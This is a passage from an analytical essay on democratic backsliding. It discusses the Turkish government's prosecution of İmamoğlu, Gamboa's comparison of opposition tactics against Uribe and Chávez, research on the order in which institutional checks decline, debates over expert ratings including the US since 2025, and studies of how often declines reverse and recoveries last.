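An incumbent facing a strong challenger can accept defeat, as Orbán did in 2026. The AKP instead tried cancelling the vote in Istanbul in 2019. This hurt the party far more than accepting the first result would have, because it lost the rerun by a landslide and İmamoğlu became a national figure.

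Removing a candidate well before an election denies voters an early chance to respond. Istanbul's voters could punish the annulment within seven weeks, but when İmamoğlu was arrested in March 2025, the next presidential election was not due until 2028. Svolik expects voters to punish violations less when the violations are harder to see or further in the past, and he thinks the punishment in Istanbul may be close to the most that voters will impose. More is also at stake in a national election, for both policy and democracy, so he can't say whether voters would punish a government more or less than they did in Istanbul.

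Banning one politician may not stop the opposition from winning, since the party can choose another candidate. Venezuela's government barred Machado in 2024 and then lost to her replacement by a wide margin. The ruling against the CHP therefore matters for İmamoğlu's case, whatever the judges' motives, because it took Turkey's oldest party away from the people who had backed him. They had to build a new one less than two years before the election is due.

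The government needed only a compliant electoral council to cancel the Istanbul election, but removing a candidate by prosecution requires control of more institutions. Prosecutors have to bring charges, judges have to keep the candidate in custody, and higher courts have to let convictions and bans stand. In Turkey, one council appoints, transfers and disciplines both judges and prosecutors. The government tightened its control of that council in 2014 and dismissed thousands of judges and prosecutors after the failed coup of 2016. Since the constitutional changes of 2017, the president has chosen four of the council's thirteen members and parliament seven, and the other two are the justice minister and a deputy. The president has also appointed university rectors since 2016, which may have made it easier to annul İmamoğlu's degree.

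These earlier captures probably made İmamoğlu's removal possible. An independent court might still have convicted him of corruption, and some of the charges could be true. But independent institutions seem much less likely to have annulled his degree the day before his arrest, jailed his lawyer and reinstated a party leader whom delegates had voted out.

But captured courts do not explain why the government prosecuted İmamoğlu when it did. It already controlled much of the judiciary in 2019, when it relied on the electoral council instead. It had little reason to prosecute him before he won Istanbul, and the charge of insulting officials arose from a remark about the annulment. The government may have learned from its failure to overturn that election to act before the next one.

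Turkish courts also don't always rule as the government's opponents fear, as the dismissal of Savaş's case in 2025 and the three acquittals in November 2026 show. On Svolik's account, the AKP has tilted election conditions in its favor without systematically falsifying the count, so another candidate could still beat Erdoğan's side in 2028 if the courts leave that candidate on the ballot.

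## Colombia and Venezuela: which opposition tactics slow the process

Álvaro Uribe, Colombia's president from 2002 to 2010, attacked many of the same checks as Chávez did. He tried to shrink Congress, weaken the courts and win the right to a third term. His government bribed legislators and spied on judges, journalists and politicians. But Colombia stayed a democracy, and Uribe left office when his second term ended.

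In *Opposition at the Margins*, Gamboa (2017) argues that the opponents of Uribe in Colombia and Chávez in Venezuela had a large influence on how far backsliding went in each country. She conducted 88 interviews across the two countries and studied the debates on 32 bills. She concludes that Uribe's opponents kept the few positions they had and used them, while Chávez's opponents risked theirs and lost them. If she is right, backsliding reinforces itself partly through the mistakes of the people trying to stop it.

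### Means and goals

Gamboa classifies an opposition's tactics by their means and their goal. The means are institutional if the opposition works through elections, courts or parliament, and extra-institutional if it uses protests, strikes, boycotts or force. The goal is moderate if the opposition wants to block the president's measures but let him finish his term, and radical if it wants to remove him before his term ends.

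| | Moderate goal | Radical goal |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional means | Election campaigns, lawsuits, obstruction in parliament | Recall vote, impeachment |
| Extra-institutional means | Protest or strike against a particular law | Coup, or a strike to force the president to resign |

In her account, the danger lies in pursuing a radical goal by extra-institutional means. An elected president who survives such an attempt can tell voters and foreign governments that he is defending democracy. He can then dismiss or jail opponents with little damage to his reputation, and those who remain have fewer seats and offices from which to resist his next measure. Opponents who keep to lawsuits and parliamentary procedure don't give him this excuse. They may lose most of the votes in parliament, but they keep positions they will need later.

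This works only if the president cares whether voters or foreign governments see him as democratic.

### How Uribe's opponents used delay

Uribe's opponents had about a quarter of the seats in Congress, so they couldn't outvote him, but they could slow him down. In August 2002, just after taking office, he proposed a referendum to replace the two chambers of Congress with a single smaller one and hold new congressional elections while he was popular. The opposition insisted on debating each of the sixteen questions and voting on them by roll call. Each round of debate took about seven sessions instead of the usual one to four.

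Members of Congress used the time to remove the early elections and the single chamber from the bill. The Constitutional Court then cut introductory paragraphs that could sway voters and an option to answer all the questions with one vote. The share of Colombians willing to support the referendum fell from 81 percent in July 2002 to 43 percent a year later. Because the result counted only if enough people voted, the opposition asked its supporters to stay at home. Voters approved most of the questions, but nearly all fell short of the turnout threshold.

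Colombia's Constitutional Court can review how Congress passed a constitutional amendment, but not what the amendment says. Opposition members therefore made sure that procedural faults went on the record, and sometimes created them. In 2003 Uribe proposed an amendment called the Antiterrorist Statute, which would have let soldiers gather evidence and allowed raids and arrests without a court order. During the sixth of its eight debates, the president of the House closed the session in the middle of a chaotic roll call that lacked a quorum. He reopened it after an opposition member objected that he had not formally ended the vote. Another member of the opposition then claimed that the bill had already failed and that any further vote would be illegal. The House voted again the next day and passed it. Advocacy groups used the recorded objection in their lawsuits, and in 2004 the court struck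 down the statute on that ground.

Uribe's supporters introduced the bill for a referendum on a third term in August 2008, after collecting signatures for it. He could run in 2010 only if the referendum took place before December 2009. His opponents demanded roll calls on almost everything, including a minute's silence for a dead colleague in the House and dozens of votes on whether individual members had a conflict of interest. They released evidence about the signature campaign's finances a little at a time to keep it in the news. The bill didn't leave Congress until September 2009. A senator who opposed Uribe told Gamboa that the delay had gained them eight months, during which corruption scandals damaged the president's image.

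The Constitutional Court struck down the whole referendum law by seven votes to two (Corte Constitucional, *Comunicado No. 9*, 26 February 2010). Gamboa stresses that the signature campaign had broken the legal limits on contributions. The court would not normally have examined what happened before the bill reached Congress, but the opposition's complaints gave it a reason to ask for the documents. It also relied on its own doctrine that Congress may amend the constitution but not replace it. Gamboa notes that this doctrine often divides the justices, and that documented fraud was a safer ground for ruling against such a popular president. The election was three months away, so Uribe had no time to try again.

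Gamboa credits the opposition's delays with protecting the court's independence, but the appointment rules probably mattered at least as much. The Senate elects the nine justices for single eight-year terms. The president nominates candidates for only three of the seats, and two other high courts nominate candidates for the other six. Uribe interfered in some of the appointments, but he couldn't fill the court by himself as Fidesz did in Hungary. In 2005 the court had upheld the amendment that let him run for a second term, so it wasn't simply hostile to him.

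### What Chávez's opponents lost

By early 2002 Chávez's opponents were in a stronger position than Uribe's ever were. They had won a third of the seats in the National Assembly in 2000, and defections from the government's side had raised their share to almost half. About half of the Supreme Tribunal's justices favoured them, although Chávez's allies had chosen the tribunal only two years earlier. They also had the support of most of the private media, some army officers and the managers of PDVSA, the state oil company.

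In November 2001 Chávez decreed 49 laws, including some that strengthened state control over land and PDVSA. Business leaders, the largest union federation and media owners organized protests demanding that he resign. In April 2002 opposition leaders turned a huge march into a coup. Their interim government closed the National Assembly and annulled the constitution. This divided the opposition and rallied Chávez's supporters, and he was back in power within two days.

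The coup gave Chávez a justification for purging the army and showed him which officers to remove. Prosecutors charged two generals and two admirals with rebellion, and by September the government had demoted, dismissed or retired about 200 officers. Chávez's approval rating rose from 35 percent in February to 45 percent in June. The purge may also have helped Maduro years later, when the army's loyalty let him enforce the tribunal's rulings against parliament.

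In December 2002 the opposition called a general strike that included PDVSA. It was planned for two weeks, but the organizers extended it indefinitely to force Chávez out. The strike cost the economy about 4.5 billion dollars in two months. Chávez got the oil flowing again with the army's help, then fired about 18,000 PDVSA employees and replaced them with loyalists. The opposition could no longer supervise how the government used oil money, and Chávez spent more of it on social programmes as oil prices rose. The opposition also lost bargaining power. According to Gamboa, it could have pressed for an early presidential election before the strike, but afterwards it had to settle for the recall vote that the constitution already provided.

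Chávez won that vote in August 2004. The opposition's radical wing claimed fraud, and in 2005 the opposition parties boycotted the parliamentary election, hoping to discredit Chávez and force him to resign. Polls suggested they could have won about 30 percent of the seats, but the boycott left them with none, and the government could pass whatever it liked without a pretext. The average time to pass a government bill fell from 217 days in the old assembly to 37 in the new one. The new assembly also replaced opposition sympathizers on the tribunal and the electoral council, and changed its rules to prevent obstruction after the next election.

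For more than a year in 2003 and 2004, opposition deputies used procedure to hold up the law enlarging the tribunal. But 30 percent of the seats would not have been enough to block even decisions that required a two-thirds majority, so taking part in the 2005 election would probably have slowed the government rather than stopped it.

Colombia's opposition had also told people not to vote, in the 2003 referendum, and the tactic worked. The voting rules offer a simpler explanation for the different outcomes than Gamboa's, which is that the Colombians wanted to defeat a set of reforms while the Venezuelans wanted to bring down a president. Colombia's referendum had a turnout threshold, so every supporter who stayed at home helped to defeat it. Venezuela's parliamentary election had no threshold, so a boycott could only give seats away.

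### Attempts to remove an incumbent early

Cleary and Öztürk make a related argument about Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela. They distinguish only between oppositions that try to limit the incumbent's measures and wait for the next election, and those that try to remove him sooner. They care less than Gamboa about whether the means are institutional, because legal means can also do damage, for instance when an opposition gets friendly judges to ban the governing party. The advantage of waiting is that an incumbent may become unpopular for many reasons before the next election.

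They also count more outcomes as failures. Democracy breaks down if the incumbent takes over or if somebody removes him unconstitutionally, as the Thai army did to Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006. It survives if he eventually loses office in the normal way. They find that aggressive opposition tactics made the breakdowns in Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand worse, and that moderation helped preserve democracy in Ecuador and, for many years, in Bolivia.

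Gamboa describes Bolivia and Ecuador very differently from Cleary and Öztürk. She argues that Bolivia's opposition used radical tactics, Ecuador's used illegal ones, and both lost ground as a result. Her later work counts both countries as cases where the president succeeded in eroding democracy. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Cleary and Öztürk set a stricter standard for calling a country authoritarian. But the two accounts disagree about the opposition's behaviour as well as the outcome, and each fits its authors' theory. Scholars who already know the outcome may find it easy to see the tactics their theory predicts.

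### Do radical tactics cause defeat, or follow from it?

Gamboa's 2022 book extends the comparison to eleven Latin American presidents who tried to remove checks gradually. Erosion followed in three of the four cases where the opposition used radical extra-institutional tactics, and in two of the seven where it was more moderate. This fits the pattern she expects, but with so few cases it isn't strong evidence. If the five cases of erosion were assigned to the eleven presidents at random, the result would fit her pattern at least this well about one time in five.

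An opposition may also turn radical because it is already losing. In a made-up example, patient opponents have a 40 percent chance of eventually stopping the president, and a failed attempt to oust him cuts this to 10 percent. A successful attempt leaves a working democracy only half the time. An attempt then makes sense only if it is more than 75 percent likely to succeed. But if the president has captured so many checks that patience has only a 15 percent chance of working, an attempt makes sense if it is more than 12.5 percent likely to succeed. Desperate oppositions would therefore make more attempts and also lose more often, even if the attempts did little harm.

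Cleary and Öztürk's evidence partly fits this explanation. They find that the incentives for moderation weaken over time, and that irregular attempts to remove an incumbent are especially likely after electoral defeats. The Venezuelan boycott followed such a defeat. The coup is harder to explain as desperation, because Chávez's opponents were gaining seats and judges and his approval rating was low. They seem to have overestimated their strength, which is good evidence for Gamboa's view that they had a choice. It is less clear that the coup and the strike caused everything that followed. Chávez had decreed more state control over PDVSA before either, so he might have replaced its managers anyway, though he probably wouldn't have replaced 18,000 employees within months.

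Another objection is that Uribe was weaker than Chávez to begin with. Gamboa replies that Uribe was far more popular, and that Chávez looked close to falling between 2001 and 2003. But Chávez had more control over institutions, because his constituent assembly had replaced Congress and the highest court before the opposition's first radical move. Uribe never had such an assembly or an oil boom to pay for his project. When his opponents' patience worked, he still needed the approval of a court he hadn't chosen.

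Uribe also obeyed the court. Gamboa thinks a ruling on weaker grounds would have been easier for him to ignore. That is plausible, but even a well-argued ruling can't force a president from office. If Uribe had defied the court, the outcome would have depended on the army, Congress and his own allies.

### When protest works and elections don't

South Korean protesters twice demanded a president's early removal without harming democracy. In late 2016, huge crowds marched weekly to demand that President Park Geun-hye resign over a corruption scandal. Parliament impeached her that December, with many members of her own party voting in favour, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Crowds gathered outside parliament while members entered and voted to end it. Parliament impeached Yoon after further protests, and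 the court removed him in April 2025.

South Korea's protesters could pressure a parliament and a court that were still able to remove the president lawfully, although protesting to demand a president's early exit resembles the tactic Gamboa warns against. Chávez's opponents had no such route in 2002, and their interim government attacked the institutions it claimed to be saving. The comparison is also imperfect because Park fell over corruption and Yoon attempted an executive coup, which is much easier to recognize than the slow capture of a court.

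Institutional tactics alone can also fail. Venezuela's opposition relied on them in 2024, winning the presidential vote and documenting its victory, but Maduro stayed in office. In the University of Notre Dame's *Lessons from Venezuela's democratic collapse*, Gamboa says that winning an election is not enough to bring about a transition, and that combining institutional and non-institutional strategies would probably be more powerful. This is compatible with her theory, which never ruled out protest, but it makes the advice harder to follow, because once a government ignores election results, a protest to enforce them is also a protest to remove the president.

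Turkey's opposition has relied mainly on elections, as *A Long Battle* (2025) finds, and its limited access to the legislature has mostly kept it from joining forces with street protest. Its restraint didn't stop Erdoğan from using soldiers' failed 2016 coup to justify purging judges and prosecutors. An opposition can't always control who acts in its name or against the same enemy. Colombia's left-wing parties faced a similar risk because guerrillas were fighting the state, and Gamboa credits the parties with keeping their distance from the guerrillas.

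### Alarm and caution

Choosing the right tactics also requires opponents to agree on how serious the danger is. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, distinguish three reactions. "Cautioners" see some violations but no imminent threat to democracy, and want to keep to normal opposition. "Alarmists" think democracy is in immediate danger and call for extraordinary measures, such as a general strike. "Strategic alarmists" see the same danger but avoid the most disruptive methods because they think the public isn't convinced or the government is too strong.

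Turkey's 2010 constitutional referendum divided people in this way. The government put 26 amendments to a single vote. Most extended rights, but a few made it possible to pack the judiciary. Many cautioners voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Some strategic alarmists also voted for it, hoping to reduce polarization and keep the government on a democratic path. The alarmists turned out to be right about the courts. Restraint can therefore mean helping to pass the measure that does the damage, a risk that Gamboa's comparison tends to obscure.

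Raising the alarm about unfair elections can also discourage opposition supporters from voting. After Venezuela's opposition parties called the 2004 recall vote fraudulent, they struggled to persuade their own supporters to vote in local elections later that year. Turkish opposition politicians have tried to avoid this mistake by insisting in public that elections are winnable, while admitting in private how unfair the conditions have become.

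Opponents often unite only after the danger becomes obvious. In March 2025, the Democratic leader in the US Senate infuriated many in his party by helping the Republicans avoid a government shutdown. By late January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, the Democrats were united in threatening a partial shutdown unless policy changed.

Capoccia (2026), in *Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies*, describes a temporal paradox. Defenders of democracy have many tools early on but can't agree that they need them, and by the time they agree, the government has taken some of the tools away. This would help backsliding reinforce itself even when opponents learn from their mistakes. Capoccia thinks that outside information about a leader's intentions, or defensive rules that already exist, can help people act sooner. The Colombian court's power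 to review amendments, which predated Uribe's presidency, is a good example of such a rule.

Somer and McCoy suggest that a shared view of the threat may matter more than a correct one. That seems too strong, since Venezuela's opposition parties agreed to boycott the 2005 legislative election and lost every seat. In 2015 they agreed to coordinate their candidates and won two thirds of the assembly, but by then the government controlled a court that could overrule the assembly.

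## Do checks fall in a fixed order, and can the decline be measured?

Venezuela's government replaced the highest court in 1999 but did not override a presidential vote until 2024, while Fidesz changed Hungary's Constitutional Court, media and election law within about two years. If governments everywhere removed checks in the same order, their opponents would know what to watch for, and the order might help show which losses make others possible. Researchers have looked for such an order in V-Dem's expert ratings and reached conflicting conclusions.

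### Comparing indicators two at a time

*Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) covers all 69 completed episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy declined substantially. It uses 31 V-Dem indicators, all on a scale from 0 to 4. Of these, 7 measure horizontal accountability, 13 diagonal and 11 vertical.

The method compares each pair of indicators to find which is rated higher during the episodes. Suppose a country's rating for parliamentary investigations goes from 4 to 2, 1 and 1 over four years, while its rating for multiparty elections goes from 4 to 4, 4 and 2. Elections are rated higher in three of the four years, which is taken as a sign that they declined later. Each indicator then gets a score, which is the number of indicators usually rated above it minus the number usually rated below it. The score can range from 30, for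 an indicator that declined before all the others, to −30.

On average, horizontal accountability declines first, then diagonal, then vertical. Sato and colleagues had expected diagonal accountability, which comes from media and civil society, to decline first, because the political scientist Juan Linz had described older breakdowns as starting when anti-democratic movements arose and governments restricted liberties to contain them. Some indicators don't follow the average order. Harassment of journalists, for example, is among the first to worsen.

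The order depends partly on a country's history. Where democracy has lasted longer, censorship and repression of civil society tend to come earlier, perhaps because the courts and electoral bodies are harder to attack. Since 1994, the courts have tended to decline earlier in the process than before, and the media and civil society later.

The method infers timing from levels, so a check that was already weak when the episode began looks like one that fell early, even if its rating never changed. The right to vote ranks last, probably because modern governments rarely take it away. Sato and colleagues found that starting levels don't explain the differences between historical periods, but starting levels could still explain part of the overall order.

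Checks declined in almost the same order whether or not democracy survived, but oversight of the executive, parliamentary investigations and the independence of the electoral body declined earlier in the countries where democracy broke down. Sato and colleagues therefore suggest treating early losses in these areas as warning signs.

That finding is fragile, because democracy survived in only 7 of the 69 episodes. With about 90 percent ending in breakdown, almost any group of episodes would "typically" end that way, whatever was lost first. The study left out another 12 episodes that were still under way at the end of 2021. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), a later version with 63 episodes up to 2022, reports the same general order and again finds it very similar in breakdowns and survivals. Its abstract does not include the warning signs among its three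 main findings.

### Eight kinds of trajectory

Wunsch and Blanchard (2022), in *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies*, find "no universal template" for backsliding. They followed 79 countries that became democracies in or after 1974, from each country's first transition to 2020. For each year, they classified each country's elections, its media and civil society, and its courts and parliament with labels such as "weak judiciary" or "partial attacks". They then measured how many changes it would take to turn one country's history into another's, and grouped the most similar histories.

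This produced eight groups. Four of them, with 35 countries, were broadly stable, though many of these countries were stable at a low level. The other four showed different kinds of backsliding:

- Countries such as Serbia and Nicaragua fell back on almost every dimension.
- Eight countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America lost ground almost entirely in media and civil society.
- The Czech Republic, Brazil and others saw similar losses, and often falling turnout, but their courts and parliaments mostly held up.
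- Poland, the Philippines and others came under attack on all three dimensions.

Wunsch and Blanchard conclude that media and civil society are the most vulnerable and often the first to weaken. Courts and parliaments tend to last longer, but where governments dismantle them, elections usually deteriorate too. An earlier comparison of the eight steepest declines between 2010 and 2020, which Sato and colleagues cite, found that governments usually repressed the media, academics and civil society before they changed formal institutions.

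Both studies use V-Dem data, so the disagreement must come from the choice of countries and the method. Sato and colleagues include only countries whose democracy score fell a long way. Wunsch and Blanchard also include countries where the government harassed journalists but went no further. If attacks on the media are common but go furthest where courts and parliament are already weak, Sato and colleagues would tend to find weak courts early on, and Wunsch and Blanchard would find many attacks on the media.

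The two studies can also both be right because an average order need not be the order in most countries. Suppose courts fall before the media in 60 percent of countries, and the media fall before elections in 60 percent. The average order is then courts, media, elections, but as few as 20 percent of countries may follow it. Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), four of whom worked on the 2022 paper, similarly point out in *Chains in episodes of democratization* that comparing institutions two at a time, and then combining the results across countries, reveals little about long sequences.

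The studies recommend watching for different warning signs. Wunsch and Blanchard would watch for attacks on journalists and civic groups, while Sato and colleagues would watch the auditors, parliamentary committees and electoral commission. Both lists are short, so an observer could use both.

### Why a common order would not show that one loss causes the next

Even if checks usually fall in the same order, that doesn't show that removing one makes the next easier to remove. Governments may start with the checks that are easiest to remove, or with those that bother them most. A landslide like Fidesz's in 2010 could also let a government remove all of them in any order. Sato and colleagues say that they have not tested whether the order has any causal effect, and that outside events such as recessions may explain part of their results.

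The lack of a common order wouldn't disprove self-reinforcement either. If a captured court protects attacks on the press, and a captured press protects attacks on the courts, backsliding could reinforce itself whichever was captured first.

Sequence studies also can't explain why some countries start to decline and others don't. Van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, addresses this by pairing countries. For each of 50 episodes since 1990 in which an elected government weakened democracy, he looks for another democracy in the same region that had nearly the same institutional ratings over the two preceding years but did not then decline. He repeats the search 21 times, each time leaving one characteristic, such as the independence of the high court, free to differ. If the countries that avoided decline consistently had more independent high courts than their partners, that would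 suggest that such courts protect democracy.

He finds no clear sign that any single formal institution affects whether a country starts to decline. Only ideological polarization has a consistent effect. Countries where political disagreements led to fewer clashes were less likely to start declining, which fits Graham and Svolik's evidence on polarized voters.

The result is weaker than it looks. With 21 comparisons and the usual 5 percent threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if none of the characteristics mattered. Van Lit ran six statistical models for each comparison, and one comparison was significant in all six. But the models all use the same matched countries, so their agreement adds little evidence. The comparisons have at most 48 pairs each, and many of the matches are loose. Van Lit warns that failing to find an effect of courts or parliaments doesn't show that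 they have none.

The dates are another problem, because the dataset starts an episode at the first small drop in a country's score. It therefore dates Hungary's decline from 2006, when the Socialists were in power, and Venezuela's from 1998, before Chávez took office. To test parliamentary investigations, van Lit matches Hungary in 2004 and 2005 with Albania in 2013 and 2014. That comparison is weak evidence of how strong Hungary's checks were when Fidesz began removing them in 2010.

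Even a perfect version of this design would explain only how backsliding starts. To find out whether capturing a court makes the next step easier, researchers would need to compare equally strong governments that differed, by luck, in whether they could capture the court. Judges' deaths and retirements could create that difference, since some new governments can fill several seats on the highest court in their first year and others can fill none. If the governments with early vacancies later got more of their media and election laws past the courts, the vacancies would probably be the reason, provided the two groups were otherwise alike.

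Such a study would need a list of everything governments attempted, including what failed. V-Dem's yearly ratings can't supply this list, because a blocked bill may leave a country's score unchanged. The study would also need enough attempts to detect an effect. If a captured court raised the success rate of later steps from 50 to 70 percent, researchers would need about 90 attempts with a captured court and 90 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Przeworski counts only some twenty to forty backsliding governments. Each makes many attempts, but those attempts aren't independent.

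### Could the experts be wrong?

These studies depend mostly on expert judgements. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether such judgements are reliable evidence that democracy is declining worldwide. They examined indicators that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps from repeatedly hearing about backsliding, but did not rule out a decline that only expert judgement can detect.

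V-Dem researchers replied that the objective indicators cover too little of what democracy involves, and disputed that biased experts explain the trend.

Election results do miss a good deal of backsliding. PiS captured Poland's Constitutional Tribunal and then lost power in 2023, so a count of election defeats would record only that an incumbent lost. Turnover can also stay the same while elections become less fair. If voter dissatisfaction would cut the share of fair elections that incumbents win from 70 to 60 percent, tilted rules that add 10 points would bring it back to 70. If Sato and colleagues are right that elections are usually the last to decline, election results should be among the last signs of backsliding.

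But Little and Meng's evidence is still a problem for the most alarming accounts. Leaders tilt elections to win them. If incumbents worldwide are not winning more often, either the tilting has been modest, or it has affected too few countries to change the global rate, or something like voter dissatisfaction has been cancelling it out, though that last explanation needs separate evidence.

Growing pessimism among experts could explain a small fall in the world average more easily than it could explain the changes in particular countries. If every expert became slightly stricter, every country's score would drop a little, but some scores fell sharply in the same years that others rose. To produce that pattern, the bias would have to be concentrated in countries whose leaders already had a bad reputation. That is possible, but Hungary's election map and Venezuela's missing tally sheets don't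 depend on anyone's rating. Van Lit makes a similar distinction and says his work requires only that some countries declined, not that there was a global wave.

Even sources that rely on expert judgement show only a modest fall in the number of democracies. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) cites Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, whose count of "free" countries fell from 90 in 2013 to 84 in 2023. V-Dem's count of democracies fell from 96 to 90 between 2016 and 2022. Kaufman objects that such counts miss countries that decline but remain democracies. Of the 24 backsliders he lists, 12 became electoral autocracies and 12 remained democracies.

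Kaufman is reassured that Susan Stokes, a political scientist who used a different rule, arrived at nearly the same list. Both lists rely on V-Dem's scores, so their agreement shows that the choice of rule matters little within V-Dem's data, but not that the data are right. Measures agree much less when researchers also vary the source. Pelke and Croissant, in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Autocratization Episodes*, compared 26 measures based on Freedom House, V-Dem and Polity (an older dataset on political institutions) and found "major inconsistencies".

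### The United States since 2025

Rating organizations agree that American democracy has declined since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, but disagree about how far. V-Dem classified the country as a liberal democracy at the end of 2024. Its 2026 report, which covers 2025, moved the United States down one category to electoral democracy, mainly because Congress and other bodies constrained the president much less. In September 2025, Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists, reported ratings closer to those of a mixed or illiberal democracy than a full one. By October, Polity no longer considered the United States a democracy and placed it on the edge of autocracy.

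Part of the disagreement comes from how the scores are built. Polity heavily weights limits on the executive, so its score falls steeply when those limits weaken. V-Dem draws the line between democracy and autocracy mostly by elections, and that part of the American score had held steady.

Trump's defenders say that he won the 2024 election, that he is doing what he promised, and that putting federal agencies under an elected president's control makes government more democratic. They also distrust the raters, since American academics lean strongly to the left. If the organizations draw on people with similar views, their agreement on the direction of change is weaker evidence than it seems. But V-Dem's experts mostly didn't mark down the elections, as they probably would have if they simply wanted to punish Trump.

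The fall in legislative constraints is harder to interpret. V-Dem measures these constraints partly by how likely the legislature is to investigate the executive. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025, and legislators of any party are less eager to investigate their own president. Single-party control can't be the whole explanation, because Trump also had a majority in both chambers in 2017, as did Joe Biden in 2021, and V-Dem still rated the country a liberal democracy at the end of 2024. But Congress still has the powers it is choosing not to use, and a new majority in either chamber could start investigating immediately, without changing any laws. In Hungary, by contrast, Fidesz's appointees to a captured court could stay for twelve years.

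Scholars also disagree about the danger ahead. Steven Levitsky, who studies democratic breakdown, called the first two months of Trump's second term the most openly authoritarian case of backsliding he had seen. Weyland had concluded in 2020 that the United States was immune to a full reversal of democracy. Matías López and Juan Pablo Luna objected in 2021 that his conclusion depended on which factors he chose to compare, and that democracy could either survive or be reversed. The ratings since then don't settle the disagreement, because Weyland's claim was about the end of democracy and only Polity, of the three organizations, rates the country as no longer a democracy.

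In the United States, a steep loss of legislative constraints while elections hold steady looks like the early part of the order that Sato and colleagues describe, although they found that media and civil society tend to decline earlier in long-established democracies than in newer ones. They also found almost the same order where democracy survived, so the order alone can't show whether American elections will be next.

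## How often backsliding is reversed, and whether the recovery lasts

By V-Dem's scores, about half of the finished declines in democracy since 1900 turned around within a few years, but few of the recent recoveries from a democratic breakdown lasted. Both findings come from much the same data.

### About half of all declines turn around

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, searched V-Dem's electoral index from 1900 to 2022 for U-turns. They use V-Dem's usual threshold for a decline, a total fall of 0.10. The decline ends once the score rises by 0.03 in a year or by 0.10 over five years, or barely moves for five years. If a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the decline's last year, they count the decline and the rise together as a U-turn. They admit the five-year limit is arbitrary, but most countries hold an election in that time,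 so opponents get at least one chance to respond. Ghana's democratization, which began in 1992, a decade after a coup, doesn't count as a U-turn because the regime that followed the coup had long since reshaped the country's institutions.

By the end of 2022, 204 declines had finished, and 98 of them (48 percent) were U-turns. In a later presentation, Nord counts 102 U-turns out of 198 declines up to 2023, or 52 percent. In the average U-turn, the score fell by 0.24 over about three years, stayed low for a little over two, and then rose by 0.27 over almost four. Sixty-eight of the 98 U-turns ended within 0.10 of where they began, 23 ended higher, and seven ended lower. In 93 of the 98, the country was an autocracy at its lowest point.

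These figures cover much more than backsliding. In 54 of the 98 U-turns, the country was already an autocracy when the decline began. Denmark is on the list because of the German occupation, so its recovery is little evidence of how voters might undo the capture of a court. A fall of 0.24 in three years also seems more typical of a coup than of Hungary's slower decline under Orbán.

V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, covers only declines that began in democracies. Since 1994, democracy has broken down in 41 of the 49 such declines whose outcome is known. Democracy returned in a U-turn after 54 percent of those breakdowns.

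Recoveries also seem to have become more common. Nord and colleagues find that 70 percent of the finished declines since the mid-1990s were reversed (32 of 46), compared with 42 percent of earlier ones. The version published in 2025 puts the recent figure at 73 percent. But these percentages include quick recoveries and leave out declines still under way, even those that have lasted fifteen years. At the end of 2022, 40 declines were still under way. If none of them were reversed, the recent rate would be 32 out of 86, or 37 percent, so the apparent improvement may not be real.

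### How many recoveries last

A U-turn counts even if the country starts declining again the following year. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) therefore checked how long recoveries lasted in countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. They call a recovery enduring if the country's score falls by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. Of 21 such recoveries since 1994, only those of Mali and Malawi met this standard, and both countries had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

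The apparent 19 failures out of 21 include five recoveries that ended in 2022, the last year of the data, and that cannot be judged yet, according to a note in the article. Excluding them leaves 14 failures out of 16, or 88 percent. The accepted manuscript says that 10.5 percent lasted, which is 2 out of 19 and matches neither count. Even some of the 14 may be counted as failures because the data end too soon, not because the country relapsed. A recovery that ended in 2019, as North Macedonia's did, has only three years of follow-up.

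The test is also strict. A fall of 0.05 is half the drop V-Dem requires to record a decline, so a country can fail the test and still be a democracy. Bianchi and colleagues report that 82 percent of recoveries before 1994 passed, which suggests the test's strictness alone doesn't explain the recent failures. However, the earlier U-turns include countries such as the Netherlands, which regained a working democracy when a foreign occupation ended. One would expect those recoveries to last longer.

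Somer and McCoy published a third count on 8 April 2026, four days before Hungary voted. They include only slow declines, which last at least five years and never exceed 0.084 points in a year, the average fall after a coup. Of the 25 countries with such a decline since 1990, four had regained their original score: Sri Lanka, Czechia, Guatemala and Poland. Only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. In 2025 Czech voters brought back Andrej Babiš, the prime minister under whom democracy had declined. Six other countries had started to recover but then declined again, six had only just begun to recover, and nine, including Hungary, were still declining.

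| | Nord and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues | Somer and McCoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1900–2022 | 1994–2022 | Since 1990 |
| Starting point | Any regime | Democracies that became autocracies and recovered | Elected governments |
| Coups | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Recovery | Electoral score rises by 0.10 | Country is a democracy again | Liberal score returns to its old level |
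| Follow-up | None | Five years | Five years |
| Result | 98 of 204 declines turned around | 2 of 16 recoveries lasted | 4 of 25 countries recovered, one of them for over five years |

The headline figures differ mainly because Nord and colleagues measure the share of declines that end in recovery, while Bianchi and colleagues measure the share of recoveries that last, so both can be right. If 54 of every 100 broken-down democracies recover and 2 in 16 of those recoveries last, about 7 of the 100 have a lasting recovery, which is close to Somer and McCoy's one in 25. The closeness is partly luck, because Somer and McCoy leave out coups and include countries such as Poland where democracy never broke down.

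The choice of index also matters because only the liberal index covers the courts, which usually take longer to restore than fair elections or a free press. Even on the liberal index, a country can count as recovered while a check is still captured. Somer and McCoy count Poland as recovered, although PiS's appointees still controlled the Constitutional Tribunal at the time of publication.

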